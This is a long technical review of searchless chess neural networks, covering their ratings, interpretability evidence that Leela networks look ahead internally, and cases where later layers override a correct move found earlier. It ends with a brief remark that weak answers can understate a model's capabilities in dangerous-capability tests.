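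Monroe and colleagues give the example of a white rook on c1. The ordinary term highlights important pieces anywhere on the board, the bias highlights squares a rook's move away, and together they pick out a pinned black knight on c5. In one head of their strongest network, the bias also changes during the game, covering many kinds of piece movement early on and mostly king moves late, when the king becomes an active piece.

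The policy output also follows the layout of the board, with a score for each pair of starting and destination squares. A pair fully specifies any move except a pawn promotion, which also requires a choice of piece.

Monroe and colleagues measured the effect of the geometric bias by training small networks of about 4 million parameters that differed in their position encoding. The network with the geometric bias was 83 Elo points stronger than the one with a fixed encoding for each square, and its puzzle accuracy was 3.2 points higher. A smaller version of it, with about 60% of the parameters and computation, did as well as the fixed-encoding network.

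They then entered their 191-million-parameter network in a tournament of players that don't use search, with 200 games between each pair. They set the rating scale by assigning DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network its published rating of 2299.

| Player | Runs per move | Rating | Puzzle accuracy | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | one | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
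| Chessformer, value | one per legal move | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| DeepMind 270M | one per legal move | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Leela convolutional, policy | one | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela convolutional, value | one per legal move | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 billion |

The policy result is the most striking because it comes from a single forward pass. A lead of 75 points corresponds to an expected score of about 61% against the DeepMind network, which uses about 56 times as much computation per move. With these error margins, the true lead could be much smaller, but results for an earlier Chessformer give it some support. Monroe and Chalmers played 1,000 games between each version and DeepMind's network, and obtained ratings of 2347 for the policy and 2385 for the value player, each with a margin of 10 points.

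These comparisons don't show how much of the lead comes from the design, because Chessformer learned from self-play games between searching programs, while DeepMind's network learned from Stockfish's scores for positions in human games. Only the experiment with the small networks isolates the effect of the attention bias, and the 83-point difference at 4 million parameters could be larger or smaller at 191 million.

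Monroe and colleagues also report that Chessformer added over 100 Elo points to the full Leela engine, which uses search. They compared two copies of the engine at three time controls, one with Chessformer and one with a convolutional network of about the same size. Engines with Chessformer networks also finished ahead of Stockfish in several major computer tournaments. These results don't measure strength without search, where the same change of network added 278 points for the policy player and 298 for the value player. The gain may be smaller with search because search can correct some of a weaker network's mistakes, but Elo differences from such different pools of players aren't strictly comparable.

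### Searchless results from late 2026

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve Chessformer's policy by training the network further through self-play without search. Their best version was rated 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points above the original's 2374 and scored 52% against it over 1,000 games. They acknowledge that even this small gain may overstate the method's benefit, because they picked the best of many training runs.

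A version trained on puzzles alone improved its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%, a larger gain than any of the self-play versions made, but its rating fell by 258 points. A puzzle solver knows there is something to find, while most positions in a real game have no winning tactic and the player still has to choose a sensible move. Puzzle accuracy is still useful for comparing networks with similar training, but it is a poor substitute for game results once someone has optimized for it.

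Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, rated DeepMind's three networks on another scale. Each played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish limited to a nominal rating of 2000. The 9M network was rated 2403, the 136M 2584 and the 270M 2505. DeepMind found the opposite order for the two larger networks. However, they scored roughly 97% and 95%, so the 79-point gap between them comes from about two games in a hundred. Leela's engine kept crashing on Badanin's machines, so there are no comparable ratings for Leela's networks.

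QUEEN, a model by Bhaskar and colleagues, has the highest recent rating, an estimated 2697. It connects a newer Leela network, BT5, to a language model that writes an explanation and then names its move. Because it can spread its work over many forward passes, it isn't searchless in the sense of using one forward pass, or one per legal move. Its rating also depends on the scale. Badanin measured QUEEN at 2354 in 200 games against the limited Stockfish, below all three DeepMind networks.

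BT5 itself may well be stronger than any of the searchless players in these tables. Bhaskar and colleagues call its play without search "near-superhuman", but that label needs at least as much caution as "grandmaster". Chessformer's value player, at 2466, is the strongest searchless player rated on the scale on which DeepMind's network scores 2299.

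## Evidence that networks look ahead internally

Researchers have studied the internals of several chess networks, mostly Leela networks, to find out how they choose their moves. Jenner and colleagues tested whether the move chosen by a Leela network with 109 million parameters and 15 layers, running without search, depends on information about later moves.

In their running example, White is to play and the black king is on h8, with a pawn in front of it on h7. White's only winning move is knight to g6, which gives check. Black has to capture the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the column in front of the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The line is three plies long, and without the final rook move White would just have lost a knight.

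A network might choose this sacrifice because its layers represent the rook's later move to h4, or because it has learned that a knight does well on g6 in similar positions. Leela computes each move's score from the activations on the move's start and destination squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that it also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, the activation on h4 should affect whether Leela plays the knight to g6.

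### Finding positions where simple rules fail

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions are at least three plies long, and used a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters to remove the easy ones. If the tiny network gave any of the player's moves in the solution a probability above 10%, they dropped the puzzle. They also required the full network to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the tiny network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed.

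Leela normally receives the last eight positions as input. Jenner and colleagues wanted to make small changes to the board without inventing a matching history for each one, so they trained the network a little further until it no longer needed the history. They found that it played as well as before.

The filter makes look-ahead easier to detect but limits the results to a narrow set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two plies land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. Most of the effects are clearly stronger when the two squares match. In a comment on a LessWrong post about the work of Jenner and colleagues, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seem "much less prevalent in random states", and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

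Using only solved puzzles is harder to avoid. When the network fails, it might be following any of many wrong lines, and an experimenter wouldn't know which one to look for. But experiments on solved puzzles alone can't show whether look-ahead makes the network more likely to find the right move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that the network sometimes finds the correct move and then overrides it in its late layers.

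### Tampering with the square of a future move

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues needed a second position that looks almost the same but in which the solution fails. A program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. It kept the changes that reduced the full network's probability for the winning move to below 10% while hardly affecting the tiny network's, then chose the one that altered the tiny network's output least. Such a change should have little effect on a simple rule about the current board. In the running example, the altered square is h6.

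They then used activation patching on one square in one layer at a time, with activations from the altered position. They measured the damage as the fall in the log odds of the winning move, where p is its probability:

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

In the running example, h6 matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The results for h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the two inputs differ only on h6 and the network computes the score of the knight's move partly from g6. The network's design does not explain the result for h4.

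The same pattern holds on average. Replacing the activation on the third ply's destination square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest reduction from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first ply's destination. Those reductions averaged 0.55, enough to take a probability from 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it picks the most influential of the 61 remaining squares separately for each puzzle, so the third ply's square probably doesn't stand out just because some squares matter more than others in general.

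The destination of the second ply has no comparable effect, even when it differs from that of the first. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter much. They also suggest that, under minimax, an intervention that hides the opponent's best reply would not make White's first move look worse, so the move's probability would not fall.

The effect varies a lot between puzzles, despite the averages. In *38.3*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Erik Jenner said that some puzzles show no effect. The team looked at some of these and could explain many of them, but Jenner accepted that this might not convince readers. Jenner's best guess was that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that in many positions heuristics already give the right answer, so damaging the look-ahead changes nothing. That is plausible, but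 it would make look-ahead very hard to rule out in any position where an intervention has no effect.

### Carrying information from h4 to g6

If the network chooses the knight's move because of the rook's later move, some part of it has to carry information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. L12H12, the twelfth head in the twelfth layer, had by far the largest effect.

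An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square receives from every square. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one that carries information from the third ply's destination to the first's (from h4 to g6 in the example). In over 10% of puzzles, setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together did much less damage.

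This is perhaps their most striking result, because the experiment changes only one of the network's about 1.5 million attention weights. A rule based only on the knight and the squares around g6 would not use a link to h4. But the loss was smaller than 1.5 in the large majority of puzzles, so the network can't rely on L12H12 alone. When the first two plies land on different squares, the single weight also matters less than the other 4,095 combined, which suggests that the head may have another function in those puzzles.

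The network also has to work out what the rook would do on h4. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. A rook head can pass information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack, even while the rook is still on d4. To test whether the network uses the heads this way, they took puzzles longer than three plies, so that the third ply still had consequences to work out. They blocked information flowing out of the third ply's destination square, except to the square the piece would come from, and only in the heads for that type of piece.

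The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. The heads probably have simpler functions as well, such as detecting which pieces are under attack now. But the result is what one would expect if the network used them to evaluate a piece on a square it hasn't reached yet.

### Reading the third ply from the activations

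Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third ply. The probe starts from the destination of the first ply, t₁, and gives every square y a probability of being the destination of the third, t₃:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (U h_y) · (V h_t₁)

Here h_y is the list of numbers that the network holds for square y after a given layer, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The formula copies the way an attention head computes its weights, because the head L12H12 already picks out the right square with this kind of comparison. A similar second step predicts where the moving piece starts.

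On puzzles it was not trained on, the probe identified the third ply's destination square 92% of the time from the activations after layer 12. Its accuracy was 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters. Random guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, but the probe did better because even a random network passes along some information about where the pieces are.

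The comparison with a random network shows that the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself, but not that the network represents the third ply as a future move. A trained network will represent open lines, attacked squares and exposed kings, and in puzzles with one forced sequence a probe might infer the rook's destination from those. A stricter comparison would use a well-trained network that fails the same puzzles.

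Jenner told Filan that claims about the network's mechanism would be worrying if they rested on the probe alone. The team tried removing the direction the probe had found from the activations. This often damaged play, but so did other changes of similar size. They also had no result where using the probe made the network choose a different good move. The causal evidence therefore comes from the separate experiments with squares and heads.

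### Look-ahead or detailed patterns

A commenter on the post about Jenner and colleagues' paper argued that the network might have learned "multi-move patterns". For example, it could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, White controls g8, and a rook or queen can reach the column in front of the king. With more training, it would learn when this knight sacrifice fails, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4.

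Such a network would still need to represent whether h4 is available to the rook, so tampering with h4 would damage its choice just as it does in Leela. The reader concluded that these methods can't distinguish learned patterns from look-ahead, even in principle, because the two differ in how they produce the information about h4. A look-ahead procedure builds the line from general parts, so it could handle a bishop blocking the mate even if no training game contained that block, while a set of learned patterns would miss it.

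Jenner replied that the difference is a matter of degree. A network could learn about the bishop's block only for a rook on h4, for rooks anywhere on that column, for all rook checkmates, or for a wider class of threats. There is no obvious step at which the pattern becomes look-ahead. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and cited the attention heads as evidence that it uses the same mechanisms across a broad range of positions.

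The reader also proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a forced mate exists, with one tactical theme removed from the examples of forced mates. If the network looks ahead, it should still be able to predict mates with that theme by following its own moves to the end. Jenner expected the network to generalize to a narrow theme even without look-ahead if the two outputs shared most of the network, so a correct prediction might be only weak evidence of look-ahead.

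The reader's view has a precedent. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that other researchers have found that neural networks can do arithmetic with an ensemble of heuristics, even though arithmetic seems obviously suited to an algorithm.

Part of this disagreement is over what "look-ahead" means. If it only means using representations of specific future moves to choose the present one, the evidence from these puzzles is strong. An activation on h4 that carries information about a rook's mate there, and that reaches g6 through a particular head, seems to qualify however the network learned to compute it. The reader wanted evidence of a general procedure that works on unfamiliar combinations, and testing for that would require positions unlike those in training. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise description of the algorithm, that they studied positions unusually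 likely to require look-ahead, and that chess itself may favour it. They also mention similar findings for recurrent networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Lines of five and seven plies

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz applied the same methods to the same network with longer puzzles. Cruz labelled each puzzle by the squares where its plies land, giving each new square the next number. The running example is a 112 puzzle, because the knight's move and the pawn's capture both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three plies land on different squares.

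The network handles these groups very differently. L12H12 is the most important head for 112 puzzles, but no single head stands out for 122 or 123. In five-ply puzzles, replacing the activation on the fifth ply's destination square hurts performance a lot in 11223 but very little in 11233.

Cruz found a rule that covers most of these differences and applies to any three successive plies that start and end with the player's own move. The destination square of the last ply has a strong effect if the opponent captures the player's piece and the player then moves somewhere else, as in the example. The effect is weaker if all three plies land on different squares, and weakest if the player's last move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved. The rule holds for the third and fifth plies and roughly for the seventh, although Cruz lists a few groups that don't fit.

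The head L12H12 follows nearly the same rule. Depending on the puzzle, it carries information to the first ply's destination square from that of the third, fifth or seventh ply, and sometimes from the fifth ply's to the third's. This is decent evidence against the narrowest version of the pattern explanation, because if the network had learned a separate rule for each combination, there would be no reason for the same head to be used at different points in a line. But L12H12 also matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in those that don't. This looks more like a set of specialised parts that the network can reuse than like one general procedure.

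Cruz reports that the network considers moves up to the seventh ply, which covers four moves by the player and three replies. The evidence for the seventh ply is weak. Tampering with its destination has a small effect in most groups, and a probe predicts it only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. Cruz describes the seventh ply as near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

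The role of the opponent's moves is unclear. Probes can find the destination squares of these moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares has no strong direct effect in any group where they differ from the player's destination squares. The network may use this information indirectly or produce it as a by-product of computing something else. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

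### Two lines in one position

In the post about Jenner and colleagues' paper, Jenner pointed out that a network that looks ahead could examine one promising line, find that it fails, and fall back on a safe move without searching any others. A commenter suggested that a network has enough parallel capacity to follow several lines in one pass, a bit like a beam search.

Jenner described an informal test of this to Filan. In a few puzzles, White had two first moves that each started a winning sequence. The network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when the team intervened on one of these moves, but when they intervened on both, it fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This would be expected if the network evaluated the position by its best available line. The team tried this only briefly, on hand-made positions, and never published it as an experiment.

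Cruz searched the whole Lichess database of about four million puzzles for similar positions. He kept those where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about the next two plies in both lines. After further conditions to keep the squares distinct, only about 600 puzzles remained. Tampering with the destination of the first ply in one line, B, raised the probability of the first move in the other line, A, as expected. Tampering with the destination of B's third ply often raised it too, and the same held with the lines reversed.

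This suggests that the network represents the continuations of both lines, which goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues published. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's. Cruz also found that in pairs of lines that both suit L12H12, the head seems to carry information along each line separately, with no sign of exchange between them. The network could be scoring each first move by its own continuation, with the comparison happening only at the output.

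A search could work that way at its top level, but minimax first has to score each move by the opponent's best reply. Jenner et al. and Cruz both chose puzzles with one clear reply to each first move, because several good replies would have made the experiments much harder to interpret. Their results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the network compares the opponent's options, which is a large part of the difficulty of planning against an opponent.

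### Separate pathways for rival moves

Lin and colleagues took a broader approach with BT4, a later and stronger Leela network, and did not choose squares in advance. They trained a simpler substitute for each attention step and for each step that transforms squares separately. Each substitute has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any one square. Ideally, each feature responds to something recognisable. For example, one is active only on squares with an opponent's knight, and another marks squares that an opponent's rook defends along its row.

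To trace the pathway behind a move, they removed each active feature in turn and measured the change in the move's probability. They kept the most influential features and connected those that affected each other. The substitutes are imperfect copies, but each explains more than 60% of the variation in the output of the part it replaces.

They then compared the pathways of the network's two most probable moves, using the 100 most influential features for each. Path overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of different features across both sets. In a random sample of positions it was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. Random sets of features would overlap by 0.17%. The overlap was 8.39% when the two moves had similar probabilities and 13.7% when they started from the same square.

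The overlap was only 1.63% in confident positions, where the two moves' probabilities differed by at least 80 percentage points. Lin and colleagues conclude that the pathways are more separate when the network is more certain. However, the second move in these positions had a probability of at most 10%, and the researchers mainly trace pathways for moves above 25% because others are noisier. Noise in the second move's pathway may therefore explain part of the low overlap.

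Two further measures track how much removing one feature changes a later one. Path cohesion is the average relative change when both features belong to the same pathway, and path coupling is the average when they belong to different pathways. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%, so features strongly affect later features that support the same move and hardly affect those that support the rival move. Some of this difference is expected, because the method groups features into pathways by the move they influence.

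These figures show that the network processes candidate moves largely in parallel, but separate heuristics for each move would also produce low overlap and low coupling. Leela's output design also encourages this separation, because it computes a move's score from the move's start and destination squares. Lin and colleagues say their findings are consistent with this design, and show that the influential features concentrate on those two squares in the later layers. Stronger evidence of look-ahead would be a feature that represents an opponent's reply, lowers the score of the move that reply refutes, and loses its effect when the opponent has a better reply.

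Some of their individual cases do support look-ahead. They traced a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook's mate on h4, the combination from Jenner and colleagues' running example. The pathway for the knight's move included features for the black pawn's defence of g6 and a group of rook-attack features on h4. Later features carried information from h4 back to g6. This result makes the original finding more credible because it comes from a different network and method. In a harder position, the pathway for a knight sacrifice also seemed to include a plausible reply by the opponent's queen.

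### A mate in one that the network undervalues

Another of Lin and colleagues' cases shows how far the network is from an exact search. White can checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7, and gives a queen capture on d7 26.1%. A program that tried every legal move would find the mate after one ply.

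The pathway for the mating move contains information relevant to the mate. Three features represent the d3 bishop's control of h7, and removing them with an intervention at double strength reduced the move's probability to 0.7%. Another feature represents which squares the black rook defends. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the mating move's probability fell to 9.3%.

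The trouble seems to come from a white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving it in place but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability almost as much, to 90.6%. The proposed explanation is that the pawn protects the white queen, which makes White's position look secure and reduces the pressure to act. The large change in probability is well supported, but the explanation is more speculative. Intervening directly on a feature linked to the queen's protection raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points.

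The network solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, 89.0% of mate-in-three puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. This decline is consistent with limited look-ahead, but longer combinations are also less likely to resemble anything in the training data. A mate in five takes nine plies, and the network runs again before each of the player's moves. It can therefore choose the correct first move because that move looks strong, and find the mate only when it is closer.

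An exact search stops at checkmate and ranks it above every other result. In this position, the network rated checkmate as one of three strong moves, and an irrelevant pawn changed their order. One case can't show how the network usually works, but here it seems to have combined useful information about future moves with rough estimates of safety, and given those estimates too much weight.

### Skill and the depth of computation

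One might expect a stronger player to calculate further, and a network that calculates further to use more of its layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested the second expectation on Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes an Elo rating as an input and predicts what a person of that strength would play, so it can play like a beginner or an expert with no change to its parameters.

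The version in the study has 8 layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman removed one head at a time and measured how much the score of a given move changed. If m_l is the total change from the heads in layer l, the average depth of the computation is

depth = Σ l · m_l / Σ m_l

For example, if half of the effect were in layer 2 and half in layer 4, the depth would be 3. Litman started with 500 forks, moves that attack the king and queen together, for each of four types of piece. The main results use the positions where the fork was the network's top choice at every rating. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at each of the 18 steps between those ratings.

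Litman notes that this matches a finding that people plan more moves ahead as they gain expertise. But a network's depth is measured in steps of computation rather than future moves, and those steps could be used for anything from following a line of moves to recognising a more complicated pattern.

The other results give little support to longer look-ahead as the explanation. Quiet moves that attack nothing also shifted to deeper layers as the rating rose. Blunders that leave a piece free to capture shifted deeper too, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the network became less likely to play them. For puzzles, Litman measured how much further the solution shifted than the best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices, such as the knight to g6, it was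 indistinguishable from zero.

Knight forks had the largest extra shift, 0.51 layers. This fits poorly with an explanation based on look-ahead, because a network could learn to recognise a knight fork from its geometry alone. Litman traced much of the shift to two heads in the later layers, whose effect on knight forks grew four to eight times as the rating rose. One of them follows the geometry of knight moves and links valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them. An early head that contributes to forks by all four types of piece kept roughly the same effect across ratings.

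So the higher settings seem to add specialised computation to what the network already does at lower ones. The network may also have more knowledge at low settings than it uses. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies a chess transformer that simulates players of different strengths, and tests whether its lower-skill representations can support better moves. Litman's detailed results cover only the version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters, although early results for a smaller and a larger version are consistent with them.

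## When a network finds the winning move and plays another

A network that looks ahead can still play the wrong move. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined how a Leela network's choice of move changes from layer to layer. By November 2026 they had reworked the paper into *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which reports that the middle layers often favour the solution to a puzzle that the network then gets wrong. They used the same 15-layer network as Jenner and colleagues, again without search.

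### Reading a move from every layer

Each layer adds its results to a running set of activations, which the policy output turns into move probabilities after the last layer. The logit lens, a method first used on language models, applies this output stage early. To find out what Leela would play after layer 5, for example, Sandmann and colleagues set everything the later layers would add to zero and pass the activations of all 64 squares to the policy output. They keep the steps that rescale Leela's activations in every layer. The method involves no training, whereas a trained decoder would learn to reproduce the network's final answer, which would tend to hide any disagreement between the layers.

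They then played these truncated networks against each other, with 400 games per pair, and entered them as bots on Lichess. Layers are numbered from 0, and the output comes after layer 14.

| Moves read from | Tournament rating | Lichess rapid rating (bots only) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
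| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Output | 2268 | 2237 |

The tournament rating rises by 642 points from the input to layer 5 and by only 89 over the next five layers. It then climbs steeply, and the last layer alone adds 598 points. The middle layers may still be doing useful work during the plateau, because the lens picks up only what the policy output can already use. Information about a future move can't help the present move's score until an attention head moves it to the activations used to compute that score. Part of the late gain may therefore come from moving results that the network has already computed.

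The network's preferred move changes from layer to layer, rather than being settled early and then gaining confidence. Its ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12, while the spread of its probabilities stays roughly constant. In one puzzle it solved, its top choice was a losing queen check after layer 9, with 49% probability, and a rook move after layer 12, with 52%. Its final choice was the correct knight sacrifice, with 88%.

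### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one where the correct move is the most probable after some earlier layer but not at the output. In one example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The probability of this move falls from 88.3% after layer 12 to 30.6% after layer 13 and 5.8% at the output. The network instead retreats its queen to c8, a move with a probability of 37.0% that leaves Black almost five pawns behind by Stockfish's evaluation.

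Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, to ensure that it could finish the combination. With the same filters, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. Forgotten puzzles are therefore fairly common among difficult tactical positions, and they also occur in four other Leela networks.

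A network with many layers has many chances to land on the right move by luck, and its early layers favour captures of almost any kind, so a puzzle could count as forgotten just because its solution is a capture. In the example, Black's queen has four possible captures, which together have 98% of the probability after layer 0, when the network can hardly have worked out a mate. By layer 12, however, the capture on f1 has 88% and the other three have about 6% between them, so the network has come to distinguish the winning capture from the rest.

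### Look-ahead in puzzles the network fails

To find out whether look-ahead had broken down, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The network's final output still assigns some probability to the correct move, so they could measure how much an intervention reduces that probability.

Activation patching showed a familiar pattern, in which tampering with activations at the destination square of the third ply had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers that faded after layer 11. Look-ahead counted as present if this effect exceeded 95% of the effects of tampering with a random square, and 85.9% of the testable puzzles met this threshold.

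The attention head L12H12 also worked much as before. Removing just its link from the third ply's destination to the first's reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, this reduced the log odds more than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. In the queen example, it reduced the mating move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* had identified four further heads, of which two showed a similar pattern and two had no visible effect.

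On forgotten puzzles, probes predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so part of the difference may come from the positions themselves.

These results make a general failure of look-ahead unlikely, but they don't show that look-ahead produced the correct move in the earlier layers. A further experiment tested this more directly in 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 link displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of them, and also cutting a similar link in a second head raised this to 44.4%. Cutting the most active other link in each head displaced it in only 7.5%. The information may also travel by other routes, so 44.4% is a lower bound. In the remaining puzzles, look-ahead may have been essential or may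 only have supported a move that simpler rules already favoured.

### A late preference for cautious moves

About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the correct first move is usually a check or a capture. The network instead plays a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues propose that its last layers favour safe play too strongly. Safety here means the shelter around each king and the threats against each side's pieces.

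They measured these properties with the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. For a concept c, such as the safety of one's own king, a layer's preference is

preference(c) = Σₘ π(m) × Δc(m)

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the concept's score. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 centipawns and 30% to one that worsens it by 10, its preference is +11. Across 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers leaned towards moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

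This shift could simply accompany better play, so the researchers intervened on it. For each concept, they computed the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final output's preference, averaged over positions from ordinary games. They then pushed the activations along that direction:

h′ = h + α × s × v

h is the activation on a square, v is the direction, s is the typical size of activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. The best setting, α = −0.5 after layer 13, reduced the weight on the opponent's threats. This is a large change, half the typical size of the activations, but random directions tested the same way did clearly worse.

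Accuracy on the general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose the strength. With the strength fixed, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. At the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles.

This is good evidence that the cautious preference contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that steering works by uncovering a suppressed answer, because steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. The published percentages imply that about 450 of the network's roughly 1,140 failures on the general set are forgotten puzzles, and that steering fixed around 280 of those and 240 of the others. Making the network bolder seems to help with puzzles in general, which is unsurprising when so many solutions are sacrifices.

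The concepts might also be acting as labels for types of move. Steering the network towards captures and checks would solve many puzzles without changing how it assesses risk. Sandmann and colleagues found that concepts that distinguish more sharply between captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. All four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicts, though own king safety did so only slightly. Move types therefore probably explain part of the effect.

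The handwritten terms may not match anything the network represents, and nobody has yet traced how the last layer lowers the correct move's score. The causal tests cover only one network. Lin and colleagues offer some independent support: when a later Leela network ranked a mate in one as its second choice, they attributed the error to an overvalued defence.

The puzzle results also don't suggest that Leela would be better off without its caution. Much of the overriding happens in the last layer, and that layer adds 598 points in games. Failed sacrifices usually lose, but puzzles consist of positions where a bold move works. Solving more puzzles doesn't necessarily mean playing better games, as the puzzle-trained version of Chessformer showed.

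### The training target and the cost of the override

Leela's policy is trained to match the visit counts of a search, so its mistakes might come from mistakes in the search. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the original self-play search on every forgotten puzzle. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Measured by the network's training loss, the probabilities read after layer 13 were closer to the search's visit counts than the final probabilities were in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones.

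These positions almost certainly never came up in training. If they had, the target would have rewarded the solution. The most likely explanation is that the network learned a rule that works well in the positions it saw, and applies it to rare ones where it fails. If so, the training objective is fine, but there may be a problem with the mix of training positions.

The network's value output casts some doubt on the idea that it has "found" the win. On forgotten puzzles, it puts the player's average chance of winning at 21.6% before the move and 75.6% after the correct move. On solved puzzles, the average before the move is 63.0%. In the queen example, the estimate rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. A value estimate should reflect the moves that the network is likely to play, so a low estimate before the move is consistent with a policy that will probably miss it. But it also means that the solution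 in the middle layers doesn't appear as a win in any of the network's outputs.

The jump in value is what allows search to recover these moves. At each step Leela's search follows the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far, P is the policy probability, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c controls exploration. A sacrifice with a low P has to wait for its first visit. Once the search tries it, the value output reports a good position, Q rises and more visits follow.

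Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on the number of positions searched. They compared the normal policy with the policy read out after layer 13.

| Positions searched | Solved with the final policy | Solved with the layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
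| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

A forgotten puzzle is one that the final policy gets wrong, so its score of zero on these puzzles is true by definition. Searching eight positions fixes more than half of the errors, but fixing the last few takes hundreds or thousands. A player without search can't make these corrections, so it plays the cautious moves that its policy prefers.

### Containing an algorithm and acting on it

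A researcher who observed L12H12 processing a sacrifice could not predict from that alone whether Leela would play it, because the choice also depends on how the last layer balances L12H12's output against a bias toward safe moves. Evidence that a network contains a planning algorithm is therefore only partial evidence of how it will behave.

A poor move is also weak evidence that a network can't find a better one. Someone who saw only the queen's retreat to c8 might conclude that the network can't find a mate in two, but a slight change in how the program uses the network may be enough to produce the mate. This matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a model's wrong answer can be mistaken for evidence that it lacks the capability.

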